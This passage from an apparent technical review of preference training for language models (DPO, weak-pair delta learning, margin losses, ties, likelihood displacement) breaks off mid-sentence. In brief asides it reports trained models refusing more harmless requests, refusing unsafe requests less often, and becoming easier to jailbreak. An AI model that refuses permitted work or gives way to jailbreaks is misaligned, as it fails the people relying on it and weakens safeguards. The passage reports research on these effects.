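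### Eighty-one headings

The effect was much larger in a toy test where quality was the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response before training. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with fewer headings than that and added some comparison runs.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
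| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate the three-heading responses lowered its number of headings, as expected. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, and reversed pairs lowered the number, so the direction of the difference clearly caused the increase.

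A response with 81 headings does very well by the test's definition of quality, but it would be terrible to read. Most real qualities of this kind, such as length, detail or caution, have a best amount, and two responses that both fall short of it show that more is better but not how much more. The DPO loss for a single label doesn't set a limit either. The data could set one if it included pairs in which the preferred response has less of the quality, for example a response with six headings preferred to one with twelve. Otherwise the developer has to stop training early.

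The overshoot may be unusually large. Even SFT on nine-heading responses took the model to 24.6 headings, so a model seems to add headings very easily once it starts. The test is good evidence that training can take a model past both responses, but it gives little idea of how far a model would go on a harder quality such as correctness.

### Matching a recipe built on stronger models

The main experiment tested whether weak pairs could replace strong ones in a full training recipe. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, was among the best open recipes at the time. Its preference data came from 271,000 prompts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote responses, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts (minus some duplicates) and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that had gone through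 SFT but not preference training.

Geng and colleagues changed everything else about the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote all the chosen responses, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of having a judge compare the two. GPT-4o's judgements matched this assumption for 80.5 per cent of the pairs. They also tried two other pairings of small models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

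| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – (many models) | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original data, and the result held when the method changed. The average was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels in place of the size rule. It was 62.4 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on pairs from the same two Qwen models, and to 54.8 when trained on its own original data.

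This is a strong practical result, but it is a less clean test of the hypothesis than it looks, because Qwen 2.5 3B was not weaker than Tülu, the model it helped to train. Their average scores were level, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2. When Tülu's MATH score rose to 42.6, it may just have been learning from a model that was better at math. Its gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, is better evidence because Tülu already scored higher than Qwen there. Tülu rose from 71.3 to 78.6, while Qwen scored 64.0.

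The pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion models give a cleaner test, because the chosen responses came from a model that averaged 11.4 points below Tülu. That model was still better than Tülu at MATH, where Tülu's score rose the most. On the other ten benchmarks it did no better than Tülu, yet Tülu gained 1.35 points on average, although some individual scores fell, including both coding tests. So a model can learn from a clearly weaker pair of models, but the gain on those ten benchmarks, which is the part that is hard to explain any other way, is modest.

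Average scores also don't show how much individual pairs differ. When Geng and colleagues read pairs from their best dataset, they found some in which the three-billion-parameter model solved a problem and the smaller model did not. In others, the chosen response gave more detail, or showed its reasoning where the rejected one gave only an answer. Unlike the seasons pair, then, many pairs in the dataset have a correct chosen response. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original Tülu data. They were weaker than the original chosen responses but not bad in the everyday sense, so the experiment tests training without the best responses much more than it tests learning from bad ones.

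The difference between two models is not always an improvement, because a response can be better overall but worse in one respect, and a single label covers both. On six safety tests, Tülu's average fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the best weak pairs. Most of the fall was in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), where its score dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original data also lowered that score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably played a part. But Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu learned this difference along with the useful ones.

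### How two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a difference helps in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input $x$ is a random point in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its correct label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the true direction. Each classifier also has a direction, which learning changes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and $\theta^*$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of this angle. A classifier with $\rho = 1$ is perfect, and one with $\rho = 0$ does no better than guessing. The student's cosine is $\rho_0$, the better teacher's is $\rho_w$ and the worse teacher's is $\rho_l$.

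Both teachers label every point. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. The update from one point is proportional to $(y_w - y_l)\,x$, which is zero whenever the teachers agree. The student therefore learns only from their disagreements, and a mistake that both teachers make on the same point has no effect. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

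$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|} - \frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}.$$

The part of $v$ that lies along the true direction is $\rho_w - \rho_l$. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$, $e_w$ and $e_l$ be the parts of the student's and teachers' directions (scaled to length 1) that lie at right angles to $\theta^*$. The condition for the student to improve is

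$$\kappa = (\rho_w - \rho_l)(1 - \rho_0^2) \;-\; \rho_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_w - e_0 \cdot e_l) > 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The second term does harm when the better teacher's errors resemble the student's more than the worse teacher's do, because training then reinforces the student's existing mistakes. It vanishes if both teachers share the student's errors equally, and it helps if the worse teacher shares them more, because training then pushes the student away from those errors.

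In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to one another, so the second term is usually small. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of random pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70 and 60 per cent would improve a student with 80 per cent accuracy. But real language models learn from overlapping text and pick up the same misconceptions, so their errors are not random. If the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the formula gives no improvement once the cosine between the better teacher's errors and the student's reaches only about 0.25.

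The example also shows how small the improvement can be. If all three sets of errors were unrelated, the student's accuracy would rise with unlimited data from 80 per cent to a peak of about 80.2. The teachers' errors would then start to dominate, and with indefinite training the student's accuracy would fall to about 57 per cent, worse than either teacher's. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only for a limited number of training steps.

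Unrelated errors can't explain why SFT on weak responses does harm while DPO helps. In this example, briefly imitating the 70 per cent teacher would raise the student to about 81.8 per cent, more than the pair can achieve, because combining two classifiers with unrelated errors averages some of the errors out. The pair has the advantage when the errors overlap. If the cosine with the student's errors is 0.6 for both teachers, imitation lowers the student's accuracy from the first step, but the pair still raises it because most of what the teachers share with the student cancels. The seasons pair is such a case for a model that would itself give the distance explanation, since both answers contain that error.

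### Training on wrong answers only

Geng and colleagues' pairs often had a correct chosen response. Yao, Ding and colleagues had already run a stricter test in *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), where both responses in every pair were wrong. They sampled responses from language models on four tasks with checkable answers and discarded the correct ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time, with the less wrong answer as the chosen response.

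Comparing wrong answers required a rough measure of wrongness for each task. The table gives these measures, along with the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The last column is a range because it covers eight trained versions for each task, one for each combination of four ways of labelling the pairs and two sources of wrong answers.

| Task | What makes an answer less wrong | Correct before | Correct after |
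|---|---|---|---|
| Fill three linked blanks with names or facts | More blanks right | 55.5 | 56.5–62.7 |
| Write a person's biography | More claims that Wikipedia passages support | 2.7 | 4.3–12.9 |
| Choose the most sensible answer to a commonsense question | Higher plausibility score from a separate model | 66.9 | 66.0–69.8 |
| Find the shortest path through a network | Total length closer to the shortest | 14.2 | 17.9–30.3 |

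The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, and the answers that were still wrong were less wrong on average. Performance improved most on the two open-ended tasks. On the shortest-path task, a model that had seen only wrong paths during training found the right path about twice as often. This is the most direct evidence that a pair like the seasons pair can help a model towards a correct answer.

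Pairs with a correct chosen response helped more overall. Yao and colleagues tested these on three of the tasks, leaving out biographies, and the best average gain was 13.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the best wrong-over-wrong version. Nearly all of the advantage came from the fill-in-the-blanks task, where the model reached about 80 per cent when trained with correct answers. On shortest paths, the best wrong-over-wrong version reached 30.3 per cent and the best right-over-wrong version only 26.8. The model may learn almost as much from a wrong path that is nearly the shortest as from the right one, whereas two mostly wrong sets of names may have little in common with the correct set.

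These numbers are uncertain. Each task had between 380 and 625 questions, and only about a tenth were used for testing, so each test had roughly 40 to 60 questions. On a 60-question test, a gain of 4.5 points is fewer than three questions. Yao and colleagues also warn that the results are sensitive to training settings. On two new tasks related to the training tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points.

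More accurate labels did not reliably produce larger gains in accuracy. Labels taken directly from the wrongness measures raised accuracy by an average of about 4 or 5 points, depending on the source of the answers. GPT-4o's labels were less accurate, but they gave gains of 6 or 7 points when Yao and colleagues kept only the tenth of pairs that GPT-4o scored furthest apart. The tests were small, so this could be chance, but it may also mean that a wide gap between two wrong answers helps training more than a correct label on a narrow one.

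### Use in a released model

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work, later used the recipe in Olmo 3, a family of open models. The developers paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B to train the versions that reason at length before answering, according to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). They had first tried SFT on the Qwen3 32B responses, which made their model worse.

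A seven-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before training on the preference data. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered every score and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9, with large gains in competition mathematics and coding, although three scores fell. The advantage remained after the next stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and good chat responses. In single runs, the model trained with DPO then averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one that had skipped DPO.

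Olmo 3 used training on the difference in practice, but its chosen responses were not poor. They came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model being trained. The drop after SFT is therefore surprising, and the Olmo developers conjecture that the responses were weaker than the data their model had already learned from. Whatever the reason, the drop complicates the first condition of the delta learning hypothesis. Scores fell even though the responses came from a much stronger model, so a fall after SFT does not show that the chosen responses were worse than the model's own.

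The developers also had to stop preference training early to get good results, which fits both the runaway headings and the limited number of steps in the theorem. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, they combined pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller model with pairs chosen by an LLM judge, and *Olmo 3* reports that the two sources improved the model in complementary ways.

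## The case for making the push depend on how much better the response is

Plain DPO starts by pushing the policy equally hard whether the chosen response is slightly better or much better than the rejected one. Some researchers think this wastes information and argue that the loss should depend on how much better the chosen response is. On this view, a developer can keep the seasons pair as it is, but the pair should move the policy only a little, because the distance answer is only a little better than the July answer.

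Developers often already have data on how much better one response is than the other. Many preference datasets began as scores for single responses, and some annotators rate how strong each preference is.

### Margins and offsets

Meta used preference strength to train the reward model for Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators picked the better response and also chose one of four ratings: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The loss then included a number $m$ that was larger for stronger preferences:

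$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

With $m = 0$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With a larger $m$, the reward model has to score the chosen response further above the rejected one to reach the same loss. Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 in 2024 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew, possibly because a large set of ordinary labels already indicates something about how strong the preferences are.

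Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, made the same change to DPO. Write $\Delta$ for the DPO margin, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the scores of the two responses. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \delta), \qquad \delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l),$$

where $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the size of the offset $\delta$.

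They tested the offset method by training GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, to write positive film reviews and another language model to avoid toxic text. They then identified the trained versions that no other version beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. In six comparisons with different tasks and amounts of data, the offset method produced between 57 and 100 per cent of these versions. It also beat DPO on average in a summarisation task where people had scored the summaries.

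On general chat data the advantage almost disappeared. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores out of 10. Mistral scored 5.95 with the offset loss and 5.94 with plain DPO. In the film review test, the classifier that measured each gap also defined success, so the offsets were exact. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4 and may be too rough to help as much.

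### Soft labels and finite targets

Like plain DPO, an offset loss keeps pushing the policy to widen the margin without limit, even when the chosen response is only slightly better, because the target probability that the chosen response is preferred is still 1.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace the 1 with a probability that depends on the quality gap:

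$$p = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the probability rises with the gap. In the paper's example, the target is 0.95 for a poem rated 10 against one rated 1, and 0.7 when the other poem is rated 7. The loss is lowest when $\Delta = \gamma(s_w - s_l)$, so pairs with close ratings have a small, finite target for $\Delta$. A soft label of 0.55 has the same effect as 55 of the 100 labellers in the earlier example preferring the distance answer.

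Soft labels helped most where plain DPO did badly. Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model on answers from Reddit. They used readers' votes as scores and drew pairs evenly from narrow to wide score gaps. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.49 with DPO but rose to 7.23 with soft labels. On UltraFeedback the scores were 7.40 with DPO and 7.53 with soft labels, and a smaller Gemma model gained only 0.01. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Reddit preferences are noisier, which makes it more important to allow for differences between pairs.

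Another method, identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a finite target without using scores. In DPO's notation, with IPO's own constant set equal to $\beta$, its loss is

$$\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This stops the policy from widening a narrow margin forever, but the target is the same for every pair with a single label. Only repeated labels bring in the gap. If 55 of 100 labellers prefer the distance answer, the opposing targets of $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ average out at 0.05.

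IPO scored 6.50 in Kim and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, below the model's score before preference training. It did better in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). With Llama 3 8B, it roughly matched DPO on two benchmarks and scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

### A narrow pair and a wide pair

Suppose a judge scores answers to the seasons question out of 10 and gives the correct explanation 9, the distance answer 3 and the July answer 2. Preferring the distance answer to the July answer gives a narrow pair, with a gap of 1, while preferring the correct explanation to the July answer gives a wide pair, with a gap of 7. Let the offset be half the gap, and let $\gamma = \tfrac12$, so that both methods use 0.5 for the narrow pair and 3.5 for the wide one.

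Each pair's push on the policy is multiplied by a weight, which is $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for plain DPO, $\sigma(\delta - \Delta)$ for the offset loss and $p - \sigma(\Delta)$ for soft labels. The table gives these weights at the start of training, when every margin $\Delta$ is 0, and once the margin reaches 2.

| Loss | Narrow pair, margin 0 | Wide pair, margin 0 | Narrow pair, margin 2 | Wide pair, margin 2 | Margin where the push stops |
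|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Never |
| Offset | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Never |
| Soft labels | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 0.5 (narrow), 3.5 (wide) |

The offset loss gives the narrow pair less weight than the wide pair but more than plain DPO gives it. The narrow pair's share of the total weight falls from 50 to 39 per cent, while its absolute weight rises by a quarter. A developer who adds offsets to protect the policy from poor, narrow pairs could therefore train it harder on them, unless they also lower the learning rate.

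Soft labels come closer to making the push depend on how much better the response is. The narrow pair starts with a quarter of the weight it has under plain DPO. If its margin passes 0.5, the weight turns negative and training pushes the policy back towards the July answer. A similar limit might also have restrained the model that learned to write 81 headings, since it was trained using plain DPO with single labels.

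### Allowing ties

A judge may find two responses about equally bad and not want to choose. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for this, but in 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended it by assuming that judges declare a tie when the difference is too small for them to perceive. With a threshold $a$, the probabilities are

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(\Delta - a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2a} - 1)\,\sigma(\Delta - a)\,\sigma(-\Delta - a).$$

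A tie is most likely when $\Delta = 0$, so training on a tied pair pulls its margin towards zero. The margin is already zero at the start of training, so the pair has no effect unless training on other pairs moves the margin away from zero.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built this model into DPO, along with a similar one that Davidson proposed in 1970. In translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to plain DPO as ordinary pairs made the translations worse, while adding them as ties maintained quality and kept the model closer to the reference model.

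However, the models trained with ties translated only about as well as a model trained with plain DPO on the clear pairs alone. The near-ties did more to restrain the policy than to improve its translations. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model trained only on clear pairs gave unseen near-ties an average margin of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often strongly favoured one of two almost equal translations. Training with tie labels reduced this problem, and the standard deviation fell to 1.3 under the Rao-Kupper model and 2.0 under Davidson's.

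Guo and colleagues also used the Rao-Kupper model and replaced part of a 20,000-pair dataset with ties. Llama 3 8B did best on MT-Bench with 20 per cent ties, scoring 6.91 compared with 6.74 without any. Mistral did best without ties, scoring 6.74, and dropped to 6.41 with 20 per cent. So tied pairs can replace some clear ones without much harm, but there is only weak evidence that they teach a model anything extra.

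Labelling the seasons pair as a tie would be safe because it would not favour the distance answer, but it would discard the one true thing in the label, that the hemispheres have summer at different times.

### Asking which preference is stronger

All the methods that use scores need good ones, which people find difficult to give. Two annotators who agree on which response is better may still use a rating scale differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier task, in which an annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. The annotator never has to score how much better one response is than the other, and the two pairs can have different prompts.

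Training then uses the margin of the weaker pair as an offset for the stronger one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - m\big), \qquad m = \Delta_{\text{weak}} \text{ limited to the range } [0, M].$$

The policy should put the chosen response ahead by at least as much in the stronger pair as in the weaker one. Chittepu and colleagues treat $m$ as a constant during each update, because the policy could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also cap $m$ at $M$ and compute it with a slowly changing copy of the policy to keep the loss from exploding.

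Only the stronger pair in each comparison gets a push, so the choice of comparisons determines how much narrow pairs count. If a developer draws comparisons at random, wide pairs are usually the stronger ones and narrow pairs hardly train the policy. Matching every pair with a fixed number of weaker ones instead gives narrow pairs about as much influence as wide ones. Chittepu and colleagues tried both methods with two Llama models. Matching produced a model that was better at telling which of two unseen responses was preferred, largely because it got more of the weak preferences right. Random comparisons produced a model that wrote better responses.

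This trade-off is some of the better evidence for the view, since it suggests that learning weak preferences can make a model worse at learning strong ones. But in these experiments Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's scores to compute which gap was larger instead of asking people, and they left out comparisons where the two gaps differed by less than one point. The experiments test the loss, but they don't test whether an annotator can tell if the gap between two bad answers about the seasons is larger than the gap between two bad poems.

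### Discarding near-ties

The simplest way to use the gap is to set a minimum and drop every pair below it. Meta did this when it trained Llama 3 with DPO, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues. It kept pairs whose chosen response annotators had rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. Meta had stopped using preference strength in the reward model's loss but still used it to select data. For Qwen2, its 2024 model family, Alibaba got wide gaps by sampling several responses from the current policy and having a reward model pick the best and the worst.

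This rule looks like the quality filters described earlier but removes different pairs. It would drop the seasons pair, along with any pair of excellent explanations that are equally clear. It would keep the pair in which the distance answer is preferred to random words.

A minimum gap can also be too high. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *COIG-P*, tested several minimum gaps while building a Chinese preference dataset. Fifteen language models wrote the responses, and eight of them scored the responses. Using 1,000 prompts, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the pairs that passed each threshold. The model's score on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, generally rose as the minimum gap increased to 2.0, then gradually declined.

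They used a minimum gap of 2.0 for the full dataset of about a million pairs, but the best value may differ for other datasets. They applied every threshold to the same pool of responses, so a higher minimum left fewer pairs. The decline may therefore come from a shortage of data rather than from very wide gaps. A wide gap also does not guarantee a good chosen response. Two graduate students checked 240 pairs from the finished dataset to see whether the chosen response was correct and better than the rejected one, and about 9 per cent of the pairs failed.

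### Imitating the better response in a near-tie

Pang and colleagues tried to use the pairs that are discarded when a minimum gap is required. They first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by gap size and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as the gaps shrank. They suspect that likelihood displacement is the cause, since small differences between similar responses can produce unstable gradients.

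Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest. It trains with DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 points, then with SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the initial SFT | 3.73 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
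| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO gained five points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost almost four on ArenaHard. Mistral and Qwen models also did better on AlpacaEval 2 with MixDPO than with DPO, though by smaller amounts. Part of the benefit may come from shorter answers. Pang and colleagues say the SFT stage counteracts the tendency of preference training to make responses too long, and the length-controlled win rate favors shorter responses.

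The gain for Llama 3 8B was also fragile. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, which sent more pairs to SFT, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 6.48, below plain DPO. At 1.5 it was 3.80, close to the model's score before training. When they kept the threshold but swapped the tenth of pairs with the narrowest gaps with the next narrowest tenth, the score fell to 8.72. Measuring the gap with a reward model instead of the original ratings gave 7.05, though that run used a lower learning rate.

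Whether imitation makes sense for a near-tie depends on how good the two responses are. If both are good, a developer loses little by ignoring the difference and training the model to write the slightly better one. The narrow pairs that Pang and colleagues print as examples are like this, with chosen responses that score between 7 and 8. Imitating the better response in the seasons pair would be a mistake, because it would keep the distance error and drop the useful comparison with the July answer. It would also risk the harm that Geng and colleagues found from SFT on weak responses.

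Pang and colleagues compared high-scoring ties with low-scoring ones using DPO, but they did not test the SFT stage separately on poor chosen responses. Until someone does, a developer who uses MixDPO should probably check the chosen response's own score as well as the gap, and send a near-tie to SFT only if that response is good enough to copy.

### Three against one and nine against seven

Suppose one pair has scores of 3 and 1, and another has 9 and 7. Every method above that relies on the gap treats the two pairs the same. With the settings from the worked example, both have an offset of 1 and a soft label of 0.73. A minimum gap keeps both or drops both, and MixDPO would use DPO on both. Guo and colleagues point to the reason when they discuss which tie models can work with DPO: the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only when the loss uses the difference between two rewards.

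A defender of gap-based losses can answer that gaps add up across pairs, so no single pair needs to show how good its responses are. Suppose three responses score 9, 3 and 1, and a policy gives each a probability of one third. A developer trains on two pairs, 9 over 3 and 3 over 1, using soft labels with $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 1$. The target margins are then 3 and 1, and a policy that meets both gives the best response a probability of about 94 per cent and the middle one about 5 per cent. The middle response becomes much less likely, even though it was preferred in one pair, because the gap was larger in the pair where it was rejected. Plain DPO has no target margins, so it cannot balance the two comparisons by the size of their gaps.

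This answer is strong when the data connects poor responses to good ones, but a poor pair is often the only pair for its prompt. Suppose the developer trains only on the pair that prefers the response rated 3 to the one rated 1, and the model's score for each response can change independently. The probability of the response rated 3 then rises from 33 to about 51 per cent, while that of the response rated 9 falls to 31 per cent. Soft labels still limit the damage, because plain DPO would keep widening the margin between the two poor responses.

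The defender could also change the scale before measuring the gap. With squared scores, the gap between 3 and 1 is 8 and the gap between 9 and 7 is 32, so the poor pair gets a smaller push. This is easy and may well be worth trying, but it requires scores on a fixed scale, which neither ordinary labels nor comparisons of preference strength provide. It would also still train the policy to favour the response that scored 3 over the one that scored 1, only more gently. To make both less likely, the loss would need to use each response's score separately, rather than the gap between them.

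## The case for adding an absolute standard

A judge who gives the distance answer 3 out of 10 and the July answer 2 shows that both are bad. Some researchers would use that information by adding an absolute standard to training, so that a poor response doesn't become more likely just because it won a comparison. Training would also depend on whether each response is acceptable, either on a fixed scale or compared with what the policy already writes. The policy could then learn that the July answer is worse while becoming less likely to write either.

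### Where the probability goes

DPO can already make both responses less likely, but a developer has little control over when this happens. Suppose the reference model gives the distance answer a probability of 30 per cent and the July answer 20 per cent. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Distance answer | July answer | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 50% |
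| Outcome A | 45% | 3% | 52% |
| Outcome B | 15% | 1% | 84% |

In both outcomes, the distance answer has gone from 1.5 to 15 times as likely as the July answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, both give a DPO margin of 0.23 and a loss of 0.58, down from 0.69 at the start, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They also suggest why probabilities tend to fall. Before preference training, the policy makes both responses far more likely than meaningless text. Training can erode that advantage, and once the margin is wide, the loss provides almost no gradient to restore it.

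Outcome B is a case of likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A developer may want training on a poor pair to lower the probability of both responses, but only if better responses gain from it. This mostly helps a policy that already gives better responses a substantial probability. Suppose training halves the probability of two wrong answers, the distance answer and the July answer, and all other responses share the freed probability in proportion to how likely they already were. If a policy starts with 60 per cent on the correct explanation, 20 on the distance answer, 10 on the July answer and 10 on other wrong answers, the correct explanation rises to about 73 per cent. If a weaker policy starts with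 2 per cent on the correct explanation, 60 on the distance answer, 30 on the July answer and 8 on other wrong answers, the correct explanation rises to only 11 per cent, while the other wrong answers rise to 44.

### Preferring No and getting Yes

Real networks do not spread the freed probability so evenly. Razin and colleagues showed this by training three small models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt in each run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

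Their explanation is that a network represents each word as a vector, and a word outside the pair gains probability if its vector points in a similar direction to the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. In a toy version, the network places words on a line from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference points towards agreement, so "Yes" gains probability because it lies further in that direction than either word.

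For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the vectors that the network computes just before it predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score means the network represents the two responses more similarly. On UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores always produced more displacement, while the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

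Razin and colleagues trained two models from 2024 to refuse unsafe requests, but training on similar pairs made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two responses to every request. Refusals were preferred to responses that complied, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, even though nothing in the training data rewarded compliance over refusal.

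Displacement can also accompany the opposite failure, in which models refuse too much. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight open families on safety data. DPO made the models much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. In one of the models, where the researchers tracked probabilities, those of the chosen responses fell sharply.

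### Why preventing displacement is not enough

Several remedies keep the chosen response from losing probability. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length), refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response also raised them, but by less. Cherednichenko and Klypa add a penalty that grows as the probability of either response moves away from its starting value. In their tests, this avoided most of the unnecessary refusals and came close to DPO on safety.

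None of these remedies checks whether the chosen response is good enough to justify its probability. An SFT term would train the policy to imitate the distance answer, and a penalty on movement would hold that answer near its starting probability even if that probability was far too high.

The method that Guo, Li and Chen propose shows the problem most clearly. They prove that the full DPO loss, averaged over all possible responses, splits into two parts. One part raises or lowers each response according to a score,

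$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is positive if the response wins more than half of its comparisons. The other part keeps the policy near the reference model and does not use the labels at all. Ordinary DPO applies this second part only to the labelled pairs, which is why it leaves the overall level of their probabilities open. Guo, Li and Chen restore it for all responses and treat the unlabelled ones as a single group to keep the computation manageable.

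At the optimum of the restored loss, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ equals some constant $C$ for every unlabelled response, is above $C$ for a response with a positive score, and is below $C$ for one with a negative score. This determines the level of each probability. But if the seasons pair is the only data for its prompt, the distance answer has a positive score and the correct explanation is unlabelled, so the distance answer becomes more likely relative to the correct explanation. The method also accepts a good-or-bad label for each response, but the formula subtracts the average label for the prompt, so two responses that are both labelled bad would each score zero, as if they were unlabelled.

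### Raising the chosen response or lowering both

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, instead let the developer decide whether training should make the chosen response more or less likely. In their example, a dataset's chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and its rejected responses 6. Making the chosen responses more likely could harm a policy that usually scores 9. Such mismatches occur in practice, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of UltraFeedback's chosen responses.

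Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) has two main versions. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, their losses are

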